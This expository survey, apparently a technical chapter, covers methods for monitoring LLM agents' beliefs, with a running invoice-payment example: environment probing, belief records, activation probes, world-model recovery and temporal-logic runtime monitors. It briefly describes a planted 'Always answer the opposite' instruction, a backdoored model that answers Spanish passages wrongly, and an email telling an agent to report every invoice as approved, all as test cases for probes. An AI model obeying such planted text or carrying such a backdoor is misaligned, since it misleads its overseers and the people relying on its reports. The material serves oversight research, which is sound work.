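Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, describe EnvProbe, which selects entries for an agent to verify. It gives each entry four scores between 0 and 1 and adds them up:

- *Criticality* is how much the fact matters to the task.
- *Dependency* is how directly the next action relies on it.
- *Staleness* is the number of steps since the last check, divided by ten and capped at 1.
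- *Uncertainty* is 1 minus the agent's stated confidence.

If the highest total passes a threshold and the agent has probes left in its budget, the agent queries the environment, overwrites the entry with the result and plans again. Here is how the scores might look just before the agent pays invoice 7:

| Score | Invoice 7 is unpaid | Invoice 9 is disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | 1.00 | 1.00 |
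| Dependency | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Staleness | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Uncertainty | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Total | 2.15 | 2.40 |
| Total without uncertainty | 2.10 | 1.80 |

The full score selects invoice 9 because the agent is confident but wrong about invoice 7. Removing the uncertainty score changes the selection to invoice 7, the entry that could cause a duplicate payment.

The experiments with GPT-4o mini in three simulated environments show a similar pattern. On tasks with chains of dependent tools, agents using EnvProbe ended with 43.1% of their entries correct, compared with 31.3% for agents that probed at regular intervals. Removing the dependency or criticality score lowered accuracy to 31.0% and 27.1% respectively, but removing the uncertainty score raised it to 48.8%. An agent's own uncertainty therefore seems to be a poor indicator of where its errors are.

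The evidence that probing helps is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. On spatial tasks, such as tracking objects and doors, agents that never probed ended with 38.7% of entries correct, compared with 34.1% for EnvProbe. This doesn't establish that probing does harm, because the paper's figures don't fully agree. The source of the gain on tool tasks is also unclear, because the paper counts none of EnvProbe's probes there as correcting a false entry. Song and Cai attribute the zero count to limitations in their scoring.

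Each probe also used up one of the agent's limited steps. The version without the uncertainty score kept more accurate records but had fewer steps left to act on them, and it completed only 8.2% of tool tasks, compared with 20.5% for the full version.

A separate monitor doesn't use up the agent's steps, but it can need many queries. If the record holds three facts for each of ten invoices, checking all of it before each of ten payments takes 300 queries. Checking only the two entries that each payment relies on takes 20. Before an irreversible action, checking the entries it relies on is a sensible minimum. Entries that affect only reversible actions can be checked later.

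Checking a few entries at random is also worthwhile, because targeted checks can't show how accurate the rest of the record is, and they miss errors that the scoring rule systematically ranks low. If 5% of entries are false, 20 random checks have a 64% chance of finding at least one false entry.

### When the query is out of date

EnvProbe's simulated queries always return the current truth, so its results don't show what happens when a source is out of date. Suppose a colleague in the accounts office tells the agent that invoice 7 is paid, and the agent records this correctly, but the ledger still lists the invoice as unpaid. After a ledger query, EnvProbe would overwrite the true entry with "unpaid" and reset the entry's staleness to zero, which makes another check less likely.

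To prevent this, the monitor should count an entry's age from the time of the underlying data instead of the time of the query, which is the purpose of the last column in the sample record. It should also apply an age limit, as DyKnow does, and treat any older result as "unknown", so that the result neither confirms nor refutes the entry. The monitor can then query a more current source or, if a delay would be less harmful than the risk of a duplicate, hold the payment until the next import.

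A current answer can also go out of date before the agent uses it. A colleague might pay invoice 7 in the seconds between the monitor's check and the agent's payment. More frequent checks shorten this delay but can't eliminate it. A better safeguard is to have the bank reject any second payment with the same invoice reference, if it offers that service.

These measures all require someone to know that the ledger is slow to update. This is a belief about how the environment works, and it needs a different kind of test from a belief about one invoice.

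*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two kinds of belief in separate stores. One describes the current situation and is reset for each task. The other holds rules that persist across tasks, in the form "if condition *C* holds and the agent does *A*, then *Y* follows". The system proposes one or more candidate rules when a prediction fails or when the answer to an open question would change the agent's next decision. Before a rule can influence actions, it needs support from several tasks, objects and tests, not only from the event that prompted it. When counterexamples appear, the system first narrows the rule to the cases that the evidence still supports. If too little support remains, the rule can no longer influence actions, and the system retires it once repeated counterexamples leave it with no support. The paper describes this procedure only for rules, so new observations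 have to correct the situation store.

For example, the invoice agent might have learned from its own payments alone that "when someone pays an invoice, the ledger shows it within minutes". The 10:02 payment is a counterexample. One query to the bank can correct the entry for invoice 7, but the rule also needs narrowing to "when the *agent* pays an invoice". With the narrower rule, the agent would not use the ledger to rule out payments by colleagues.

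Wang and colleagues tested whether learned rules can adapt to a changing environment in a small grid world where a key opens a door. After 20 of 40 episodes, the correct key changed without warning. In one version, the agent also had to discover that it could lift its target box only with the door shut and its hands empty. EvoBelief solved 61.7% of episodes before the switch and 95.0% after it, while the same agent without learned rules solved none. On new random seeds, EvoBelief solved 69.6% of episodes, compared with 1.3% for the agent without learned rules.

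The gains were smaller but still large in ALFWorld, the text game about household chores, where Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 66.4% of tasks with learned rules and 42.5% without them. In one task that required cooling a mug, the agent without learned rules tried to cool it from across the kitchen and never recovered. With a rule learned from cooling bread and confirmed on lettuce, the agent walked to the fridge first.

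In the grid world, the crucial rules never gained enough support without deliberate experiments. This limits the method's use for payments, because nobody should pay a supplier twice to test whether the bank rejects duplicates. The paper acknowledges that costly or irreversible experiments would need risk limits or human approval.

### A consistent record can still be false

Querying the environment can take a lot of resources, so an alternative is to check the record against evidence the agent already has. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) does this with a system called PoS, short for "Progression of States". Its record lists entities, their states and the relations between them, with a source and a confidence level for each state and relation. It also lists the information the agent still needs and the conditions it still has to bring about.

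After each observation, the agent drafts an update. A checker, which runs on the same language model, looks for entries that contradict each other or the evidence so far, such as entries that list a microwave as both open and closed. The agent revises the draft before relying on it.

This check can't detect the error about invoice 7, because the false entry "unpaid" agrees with the ledger query and with everything else the agent has seen. The agent and the checker also share a model, so they may misread an ambiguous email in the same way.

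PoS also looks for agents that keep acting without getting anywhere. Over the last eight updates, it calculates

*H* = 1 − *P* × max(*S*, *R*),

where *P* is the share of gaps that stayed open throughout, *S* is the share of updates without progress, and *R* measures how often the relevant part of the record returned to an earlier state. It calculates *P* separately for the two kinds of gap and uses the larger value. If *H* is 0.25 or lower, PoS treats the agent as stuck. Suppose the agent queries the ledger eight times to find out whether a timed-out payment went through, and learns nothing new. Then *P* and *S* are both 1 and *H* is 0. PoS would tell the agent to stop repeating the query and look for evidence that distinguishes "paid" from "rejected".

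The paper describes a real case from software maintenance in which an agent investigating a slow inventory service couldn't tell whether the service was waiting for its database or struggling with its own processing. The agent kept searching logs that were consistent with both explanations. At step 22, PoS detected the lack of progress and prompted the agent to find evidence that would distinguish between the two. After three more unproductive actions, the agent checked processor activity, and at step 27 it submitted the correct diagnosis. Its belief had been incomplete rather than false. An agent that confidently pays invoice 7 twice believes it is making progress, so this detector might not raise an alarm.

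Luo and colleagues tested PoS on household tasks, office-style tasks, software failures and medical diagnosis, using three recent language models. PoS had the highest overall score in all twelve comparisons. With Qwen3.7-Plus, it completed 88.8% of household tasks, but only 73.9% without the consistency check and 73.1% without the check for stuck agents, close to the best alternative's 72.4%. This suggests that the checks matter more than the record itself. With GLM-5.3, which was already good at household tasks, PoS led the best alternative by only 1.5 points.

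On the software failures, Qwen3.7-Plus diagnosed 38.8% of cases correctly with PoS and 24.3% when it only read its full history, but PoS used 5.06 times as many tokens, or about 3.2 times as many per correct diagnosis. All the methods had the same limit on actions but not on tokens, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. For an office that pays ten invoices, querying the bank almost certainly costs less than using PoS, and it can find errors that a consistency check can't.

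### Does the record collapse suddenly?

Occasional checks may catch the problem in time if records deteriorate gradually, but if they fail suddenly once a task becomes too large, a company needs to know the limit in advance. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (June 2026), Song and Cai claim to have found such a limit.

The experiments used three simulated environments: a puzzle about moving objects, a set of rooms with locked doors, and chains of dependent tools. Tasks varied in the number of facts to track (5, 10, 20 or 40) and the number of conditions linking those facts to actions (1, 2, 4 or 6). In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted 100 tasks at each of the 16 combinations, with up to 40 steps per task. One model call chose an action from the written record, another updated the record, and a third looked for errors but could not change anything. The simulator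 stored the true state at every step.

In the puzzle, the agent always succeeded with 5 facts and always failed with 20 or more. With 10 facts, it succeeded less often as the number of conditions rose. A finer scan with one condition put the boundary between success and failure at about 14 facts.

The records usually deteriorated before the agent attempted an impossible action. Three steps before the attempt, 79% to 88% of the record was correct on average, depending on the environment and model. By the time of the attempt, this had fallen to 37% to 46%. In 71% to 78% of the runs, the record fell below 50% accuracy before the agent attempted the impossible action, and in most of the others both happened at the same step. The median warning time was two steps.

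These figures cover only failed runs near the boundary in which both failures occurred, so they don't show how often a record deteriorates without an impossible action following. A company would need to know that to estimate false alarms. Nobody repaired a failing record partway through to see whether the agent recovered, so the order of events supports a causal explanation but doesn't prove it.

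The data doesn't fully support the word "transition". The statistical test establishes a drop of more than 30 percentage points between neighbouring settings, but a small, gradual decline in per-step reliability can produce a drop that large. Suppose a task succeeds only if all 40 steps are correct. At 99.9% reliability per step, the agent completes 96% of tasks. At 99%, it completes 67%, and at 95%, 13%. The drop looks even more abrupt when the number of facts doubles from one setting to the next.

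The researchers also chose the puzzle as their main environment partly because success in a pilot had dropped by at least 20 points between neighbouring settings, although the other two environments showed broadly similar declines. They say they use "phase transition" only to mean a sharp change on their grid, not a transition in the physicist's sense. "Steep decline" would be a better description. According to the abstract, stronger models reach the boundary later, but it was at 15.6 facts for GPT-4o and 18.9 for the smaller GPT-4o mini. The exact numbers are probably a poor guide to newer models or other ways of keeping a record.

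Overall accuracy can be a poor warning sign. In EnvProbe's tool environment, an invalid action came before the general decline of the record in 50.4% of episodes, compared with about 2% in the tool environment of the collapse study. The agents and thresholds differed, but Song and Cai offer the plausible explanation that one wrong prerequisite can invalidate an action while most of the record is still correct. If the invoice agent has 29 of 30 entries right, its record is 97% accurate, but it can still pay invoice 7 twice. The bank would accept the second payment, so a monitor that flags only impossible actions would miss the mistake.

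### Whether the record drives the agent

The main objection to this approach is that the agent may write one thing and act on another. If it keeps its full message history and writes the record as a side task, it can choose actions without using the record. The entry for invoice 7 could be correct while the agent pays from an outdated message, or false while the agent acts correctly. The monitor would then be checking a record that has little effect on the agent's actions. A gap between beliefs and actions can also arise inside a single model.

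The best response so far is to design the agent so that it has to rely on the record. Agent-BRACE's policy model can't see earlier steps, so information about them can reach it only through the record. Training only the policy, and not the belief model, lowered average success by more than 21 points for both base models. PoS also chooses actions from its record. A risk of this design is that the part of the agent that acts can't use any fact the record omits.

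EvoBelief provides more direct evidence that its agent's learned rules contributed to its success by changing its actions. In one test, the system ran the same experiments and learned rules as usual but didn't carry out the plans based on them. It succeeded less often, most of all in the task that needed several unusual steps in order. The system also logs which rule changed which action, so a reviewer can trace individual decisions.

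None of this shows that each entry means the same thing to the agent as to a human reader. Agent-BRACE partly rewards its belief model for winning games, which could favour wording that helps the policy model even if it is inaccurate. Removing the two rewards for accurate, up-to-date entries lowered success by 16 points on the original type of game and 9 points on treasure hunts, but raised it from 69% to 82% on cooking games. The link between accurate records and good actions evidently varies by task.

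None of the five studies reports the simplest test, which is to change one entry and see whether the next action changes. A company could do this on a simulated ledger by running the agent from the same starting point 100 times with the entry "invoice 7 is unpaid" and 100 times with "invoice 7 is paid", changing nothing else. If the agent pays in 97 runs with the first entry and 2 with the second, the entry strongly influences the payment. If it pays in 97 and 95, the entry has little influence, so checking it gives almost no protection against a duplicate payment.

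## Reading beliefs from activations and choices

If the entry for invoice 7 has little influence on the payment, the monitor needs another way to find out what the agent believes. Without requiring the agent to write anything down, it can look at the agent's choices or at its activations, which are the numbers its network computes while processing text.

### Training and testing a probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a list of several thousand numbers for each token at each of its layers. A *linear probe* is a classifier that takes one such list, *z*, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

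score = *w* · *z* + *c*.

A positive score means "yes" and a negative one "no". (EnvProbe's probes were something else, namely queries to the environment.)

To build a probe for "invoice 7 is paid", an engineer could take four steps:

1. *Write examples.* Generate a few thousand short logs, half of which show the invoice as paid.
2. *Record activations.* Run the agent's model on each log and save *z* at a chosen layer and token.
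3. *Fit the weights.* One simple method averages *z* over the "paid" logs, averages it over the "unpaid" logs, and uses the difference as *w*.
4. *Test.* Measure accuracy on new logs with different wording, suppliers and orders of events.

Nobody can observe the agent's beliefs directly, so the labels describe the logs instead. The method therefore assumes that the model understood the training logs. An engineer can check this by asking the model about each log and dropping those it gets wrong.

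High accuracy shows that the activations contain the fact, but not that the model uses it. Activations retain a lot of information from the text, and some of it has no effect on the output. To test for use, an engineer can erase the fact and see whether the model's behaviour changes. For a probe with one set of weights, the erased version is

*z*′ = *z* − (*w* · *z* / *w* · *w*) *w*.

Since *w* · *z*′ = 0, the probe now gives the same score whatever the log contained.

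Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, ran this kind of test on CodeLlama-13B, a language model trained on code. The model read a description of seven boxes and their contents, then changes such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and completed a sentence such as "Box 2 contains the". Probes could detect the removal at the token "jar" and, more accurately, at the token "2". Erasing the removal signal at "jar" in the early layers made the model list the jar again. Erasing it at "2" had no such effect, so the more accurate probe was detecting a signal that the model apparently didn't use.

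The difference matters because a signal at "jar" marks the jar as removed everywhere, not only from Box 2. Tang and colleagues predicted that this would cause errors when two boxes hold the same kind of object. When the text removed a pill from one box, CodeLlama-13B also wrongly omitted the pill in the other box in 56% of cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 27%. Erasing the removal signal restored the missing pill in almost three quarters of these failures.

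An invoice agent might make a similar mistake if a supplier sends an invoice twice and then cancels the second copy. The agent could treat both copies as cancelled, while a probe at the wrong token correctly shows that only the second copy is cancelled.

### Assembling whole facts

A yes-or-no probe covers one fact, so an office with many invoices would need a great many of them. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, instead build facts out of reusable parts. Their passages describe two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. From "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", the method should produce WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). It has three steps:

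1. *Find properties at tokens.* There is one probe each for names, countries, occupations and foods. A probe stores a direction for every value on its list, such as "nurse", and compares each token's activation with all of them. It returns the best match, or nothing if no match is strong enough.
2. *Bind properties to people.* The activations at "Greg" and "nurse" each contain a component that marks them as belonging together. The method measures how similar these components are for every pairing of a name and a property.
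3. *Assemble the facts.* Each property goes to the name with the most similar component.

The second step is the hardest because the researchers had to find where the binding component lies in the activations. They took passages about two people and removed the difference between their binding components, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then shifted the name's activation by *x* and the country's by *y*, and measured the average probability of a correct answer, *F*(*x*, *y*). This probability is 0.5 with no shift and rises when *x* and *y* restore the link between name and country. The second derivatives of *F* with respect to *x* and *y* show which pairs of directions restore it. About 50 of the 5,120 dimensions were enough. With 50 random dimensions, the method never got a whole passage right.

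The researchers trained the probes on simple English templates and tested them on Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2. They compared the probes with the model's own answers to questions about each passage. Each passage contains six facts, and "overlap" is the number of facts that appear in both the true list and the returned list, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. A returned list with five correct facts and one wrong one has an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71.

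| Passages | Overlap, model's answers | Overlap, probes | All six right, model's answers | All six right, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English templates | 1.00 | 0.99 | 100% | 97% |
| English short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 | 93% | 55% |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 0.78 | 40% | 26% |
| Short stories, planted instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 | 4% | 55% |
| Spanish translations, backdoored model | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0% | 9% |

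In the last two rows, the probes recover far more of the truth than the model's answers do. The planted instruction, "Always answer the opposite," is a fairly easy test because a model has to work out the true answer before it can give the opposite. The backdoor test is more convincing. Feng and colleagues trained the model to answer questions about Spanish passages wrongly, and the probes' overlap fell only from 0.78 to 0.68. In a third test, on gender stereotypes about occupations, the probes were less biased than the answers but still biased, so bad influences can affect the internal facts too.

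A monitor could use such probes to detect when an agent's statements differ from what it has understood, for example after it reads an email with instructions to report every invoice as approved. But the probes reflect only the text the agent has read, so the monitor still needs the bank feed to check whether a belief is true.

The method is a long way from working in an accounts office. It covers only three relations and fixed lists of 14 to 60 values, so it can't correctly report a supplier missing from its list. It also attaches every property it finds to some name, even if the passage doesn't connect the two. With three people in a passage, the similarity measure no longer clearly separated the second from the third, and the office has ten invoices to tell apart. The facts in each passage also stay the same, whereas a manager can approve an invoice at 9:15 and withdraw the approval at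 9:50.

### There may be no running state to read

Tang and colleagues studied this kind of change. They asked whether a model keeps track of what is in every box as it reads, or works out the contents of one box when a question requires it. They trained separate probes for each of 100 objects and applied them to the last token before the answer. Most objects never appear in a given text, so a probe that always predicted "absent" would have high accuracy. They therefore also measured accuracy on only the objects that the text mentions.

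| Question the probe answers | Accuracy on mentioned objects | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which box, if any, holds this object? | Below 0.3 | About 0.12 |
| Is this object in the box that the text asks about? | Near 0.9 | About 0.5 |

The model's activations contained plenty of information about the box in question but little about where everything else was. Probes also could not recover a box's updated contents from the phrase that described the change. The researchers found no evidence that earlier states of the box appeared in earlier layers. The model seems to gather the relevant changes all at once when it reaches the question.

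If invoice agents work this way, a monitor can't always read the status of all ten invoices from the agent's activations. After the agent has read a morning's emails, its activations may not contain a current value for "invoice 7 is approved". The monitor can wait until the agent is about to act on invoice 7 and read the activations then. Or it can copy the agent's context, append "The status of invoice 7 is" and run the model on the copy. The second option works at any time, but it may produce a belief that the agent hadn't formed and won't use.

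Propositional probes don't need a running state, because they collect information from tokens throughout the text. But when someone withdraws an approval, the text contains both the approval and the withdrawal, so the monitor's software would have to work out which one still applies. The labelling function already does this with more reliable records.

The negative result has limits. A linear probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form or spreads over several tokens. The model also had to complete the sentence without any written reasoning. Tang and colleagues suspect it had little need to keep track of the objects because the text named each one explicitly. An agent that reasons in writing or updates a belief record restates facts as it works, which gives a probe more chances to detect them.

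### Measuring the gap between belief and action

An agent can have the right belief and still choose the wrong action. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often an agent's actions fit its beliefs. Their agent, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, saw the whole of a 9 × 9 grid at every step and had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The data contain 3,194 decisions from 200 runs.

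Probes estimated the agent's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. Together they give a decoded belief, *d*(*s*), which assigns a probability to each possible state *s*. The researchers also inferred from the agent's choices how much it valued each state. Write *V*(*s*, *a*) for the value of the state that action *a* leads to from *s*. The expected regret of the action the agent took is

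regret = Σₛ *d*(*s*) [maxₐ′ *V*(*s*, *a*′) − *V*(*s*, *a*)].

It splits exactly into two parts:

belief-action gap = maxₐ′ Σₛ *d*(*s*) *V*(*s*, *a*′) − Σₛ *d*(*s*) *V*(*s*, *a*)

value of perfect state information = Σₛ *d*(*s*) maxₐ′ *V*(*s*, *a*′) − maxₐ′ Σₛ *d*(*s*) *V*(*s*, *a*′).

The belief-action gap is the loss from not taking the action that is best given the agent's own belief. The value of perfect information is the further loss from not knowing the true state.

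The timed-out payment from earlier shows the difference. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.39 to invoice 7 having been paid. A duplicate costs $100, a late fee costs $20 and a retry always succeeds. The expected cost is $39.00 for retrying and $12.20 for waiting, while an agent that knew the truth would avoid both. If the agent retries, its regret is $39.00. Of this, $26.80 is the belief-action gap, because waiting was the better choice given the agent's own belief. The other $12.20 comes from its uncertainty, and only better information could remove it.

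Okcu and colleagues compared the actions the agent took when forced to choose immediately with those it chose after reasoning. Entropy measures how widely the decoded belief spreads over the possible states.

| Average | All decisions, before reasoning | All decisions, after | States new to the probes, before | States new to the probes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
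| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect state information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Belief entropy | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

After reasoning, the agent's actions matched its decoded beliefs better, although those beliefs had become less precise. Reasoning therefore seems to have improved how the agent used its information, but not the information itself.

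That conclusion depends on two weak measurements. The position probe picked the exact cell in 34.8% of cases before reasoning and 13.1% after it. Both are above the chance level of 2.6%, but the drop could mean that position is harder to decode at the end of the reasoning rather than that the agent had become less sure of it, since the grid was still in its prompt. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of held-out actions before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. The researchers also fitted the two sets of values separately. Values that fit the agent's choices better tend to make those choices look more sensible, so some of the fall from 0.467 to 0.268 may come from the fitting.

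There is also simpler evidence of a gap. In three cases, the agent walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. The researchers also cut off the agent's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move, to track which move it favoured. In the part of the data with matching reports, the favoured move changed 682 times, but the correctness of the agent's answers to six questions about its surroundings changed at only 14 of those points.

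These forced choices could be useful to a live monitor because the favoured move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. If the invoice agent behaves similarly, a monitor could detect that the agent is leaning towards paying invoice 7 well before it sends the request, leaving time for a slow bank query. However, each forced choice requires an extra run of the model.

Editing the agent's activations was a poor way to correct it. The researchers edited activations from which they could predict how firmly the agent had settled on a move. Pushing these activations towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push of equal size. Replacing the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases. Adding one sentence claiming that the agent's second choice was correct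 worked better, switching its preference in at least 62.5% of cases, even when it was very confident.

The edits targeted decisiveness, not beliefs about the grid, so they don't show whether the agent used those beliefs. They do suggest that when a monitor detects a false belief, it should correct it in text, for example by adding "The bank confirms that invoice 7 is paid" to the agent's context.

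### Recovering a world model from choices

A company that rents its model through an API can't see activations, but it can see choices. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent contain an approximate model of its environment. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and fixed probabilities govern its changes.
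- Every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- The agent can pursue any goal made of up to *n* subgoals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. It succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the probability of the best possible agent.

Let *P* be the probability that an action leads from one given state to another. The agent's choices then determine an estimate of *P* with an error of at most

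√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose someone wants to find out how often the agent expects the bank to accept a payment. They offer the agent two ways to succeed in a simulation with 100 payment requests. If its first action is *A*, it succeeds when the bank accepts at most *k* requests. If its first action is *B*, it succeeds when the bank accepts more than *k*. A competent agent picks the likelier option, so its first action reveals which option is likelier. It picks *B* when *k* is small and switches to *A* as *k* grows. If it switches at about *k* = 95, the estimate of *P* is about 0.95.

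With *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound for *P* = 0.95 is about 3 percentage points. For an event with a probability of 0.001, it is about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. An agent can therefore satisfy the assumptions without knowing much about rare events such as payment reversals, which are among what a monitor most needs to check. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only for one-step goals, because such an agent can choose well without knowing the probabilities.

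They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. The average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The assumptions don't fit an accounts office. The office can't return to an earlier state, because the number of times the company has paid invoice 7, for example, never falls, and the agent can't see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they can only partly observe, if δ is below one half.

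The second extension is weaker than it sounds. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes acknowledges is counterintuitive. The goals in the proof refer to the true states and have no deadline, so after its first action the agent can act at random and still do as well as possible. It only needs to know the probability that the goal is about. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying environment. Adding a penalty for slow success might also make the theorem false.

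Even where the theorem applies, it recovers how the environment changes, but not what the agent believes about the environment's current state. An agent could know exactly how often payments succeed and still be wrong about invoice 7. The method also requires the agent to respond to many artificial goals, which is impractical while the agent is paying real invoices, but a company could try the method on a copy of the agent in a simulated office. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model of the environment, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. An agent that switched at *k* = 99 would be overestimating how often the bank accepts payments.

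### Forcing mistakes with valid sequences

An agent's world model can look accurate in ordinary use and still fail in unusual situations. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for such failures in 24 small models that predict the next move in a chess game. Six learned only from lists of moves, while the other 18 also learned from the full set of legal moves, the true board position or both. The researchers call a model *sound* if it predicts a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that can be continued.

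Their strongest adversary plays White. At each turn it considers every legal move and plays the one that leads the model to give the highest probability to some illegal reply. It succeeds if the model then plays an illegal move.

None of the 24 models was sound. On ordinary test games, the models with the largest training sets predicted legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. Yet the adversary forced an illegal move in 97.2% of games against one model trained on 10 million random games. Against a model trained on 16 million human games, the adversary succeeded in just under 40% of games that began with openings from the model's training data, and in 86.4% of games that began with 60 random legal moves.

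The study also casts doubt on whether models use the board states that probes decode from them. A second adversary chose moves that made the decoded board as inaccurate as possible. If the models relied on that board, this should have caused many illegal moves, but against every model trained on random games it caused them less often than random play did. For the models with the largest training sets, at least about four-fifths of the illegal moves it provoked were also illegal on the decoded board, so these models usually made errors that the decoded board was accurate enough to rule out.

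The probes read only the last layer, so the models may have used the board earlier in their computation. Balogh and Jelasity also cite studies of models that play the board game Othello, which argue that decoded boards do influence the moves. Researchers evidently have to test whether the model uses what a probe reads for each model and each place in the network.

For an invoice agent, an engineer could run a similar search on a simulated ledger. At each step, the adversary would pick the valid event, such as an approval, withdrawal, manual payment or reversal, that made an improper payment most likely. The search can't run on live invoices, but it can find sequences of events that the monitor should treat as dangerous, including ones too rare to appear in last month's records.

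### What a probe adds to a bank query

Of these methods, only probes and forced choices are practical while the agent is working. A probe adds almost no computation to running the model, but a company may have to retrain the probe whenever it changes the model.

Probes probably shouldn't block payments. Suppose the agent has a false belief about the invoice in 10 of 1,000 payments, and a probe classifies its belief correctly 90% of the time. If the monitor compares the probe's output with the true status, it will flag 9 of the 10 false beliefs and 99 of the 990 true ones, so only about one flag in twelve is right. The monitor already has the true status, so it can stop a duplicate payment without the probe. If the bank lists invoice 7 as paid, the monitor should block the payment whatever the agent believes.

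The probe is more useful for working out why the agent was about to make the mistake. A false belief is the likely fault if the probe indicates that the agent believes invoice 7 is unpaid; otherwise, if it indicates a belief that the invoice is paid, someone should look for a changed goal or a wrong choice. A probe can also check the agent's written record. If the record lists invoice 7 as approved but a probe that has passed the erasure test indicates that the agent believes otherwise, the monitor should check the approval log and stop relying on the record for the rest of the run.

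## Checking rules that run over time

Many of the company's rules concern the order of events over hours or days, so a monitor can't check them against a single state, however accurate its estimate. Two such rules are:

- *The approval rule:* the company doesn't pay an invoice before a manager has approved it.
- *The payment rule:* the company eventually pays every approved invoice.

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced as a logic for reasoning about programs in 1977, gives such rules an exact meaning. Its formulas combine facts that are true or false at each step with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "implies" (→) and four operators about time:

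| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ○φ | φ holds at the next step |
| ◇φ | φ holds now or at some later step |
| □φ | φ holds now and at every later step |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step until then |

Let *approve* be true at a step where a manager approves invoice 6, and *pay* at a step where someone pays it. The payment rule is then □(*approve* → ◇*pay*).

The approval rule is (¬*pay* U *approve*) ∨ □¬*pay*, or ¬*pay* W *approve* for short, where W stands for "weak until". Without □¬*pay*, the formula would also require that someone eventually approves the invoice, so an agent that correctly left an unapproved invoice unpaid would break the rule.

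### Three verdicts

LTL formulas describe infinite sequences of steps, but a monitor has only seen a finite number of them. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart dealt with this in 2006 by defining three verdicts:

- *Satisfied:* every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the formula.
- *Violated:* every possible continuation violates it.
- *Not yet decided:* some continuations satisfy it and others violate it.

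"Satisfied" and "violated" are the final verdicts.

*Formula progression* is one way to compute these verdicts. After each step, the monitor rewrites the formula into a condition on the rest of the trace. Write prg(φ) for the rewritten form of φ:

- A fact becomes True if it holds at this step and False if it doesn't.
- For "not", "and" and "or", the monitor rewrites each part separately.
- prg(○φ) = φ
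- prg(◇φ) = prg(φ) ∨ ◇φ
- prg(□φ) = prg(φ) ∧ □φ
- prg(φ U ψ) = prg(ψ) ∨ (prg(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)), and likewise for W.

The rule is satisfied if the new formula simplifies to True and violated if it simplifies to False. The monitor can then discard the step, because the formula contains all the information about the past that is still needed to check the rule.

Here are both rules over four steps:

| Step | Approval rule becomes | Verdict | Payment rule becomes | Verdict |
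|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:10, agent queries the ledger | ¬*pay* W *approve* | Not yet decided | □(*approve* → ◇*pay*) | Not yet decided |
| 9:20, manager approves invoice 6 | True | Satisfied | ◇*pay* ∧ □(*approve* → ◇*pay*) | Not yet decided |
| 9:50, agent queries the ledger | True | Satisfied | ◇*pay* ∧ □(*approve* → ◇*pay*) | Not yet decided |
| 10:04, agent pays invoice 6 | True | Satisfied | □(*approve* → ◇*pay*) | Not yet decided |

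At 9:10 neither *pay* nor *approve* is true, so the approval rule becomes False ∨ (True ∧ (¬*pay* W *approve*)), which simplifies to the original formula. At 9:20 *approve* is true, so the rule becomes True. If the agent had paid at 9:10, the rule would have become False ∨ (False ∧ (¬*pay* W *approve*)), which simplifies to False, and no later approval could have changed that.

In the payment rule, *approve* → ◇*pay* means ¬*approve* ∨ ◇*pay*. The approval at 9:20 makes ¬*approve* False, which leaves the obligation ◇*pay*. Because of the □, a copy of the whole rule also remains for future approvals. The payment at 10:04 makes ◇*pay* True, so only the copy remains.

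### A rule that never gets a final verdict

The payment rule is still undecided at 10:04, although the agent has done everything the rule requires. Any finite trace could continue with a payment and then only ledger queries forever, which would satisfy the rule, or with an approval and then only ledger queries forever, which would violate it. The verdict on every finite trace is therefore "not yet decided".

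A rule is *monitorable* if, after every finite trace, some continuation would lead to a final verdict. The approval rule is monitorable because an approval or an early payment would settle it, but the payment rule is not. Some monitorable rules can receive only one of the final verdicts. For example, "pay no invoice twice" can become violated but never satisfied.

Adding a deadline makes the payment rule monitorable. To require payment within three steps of approval, the company can write

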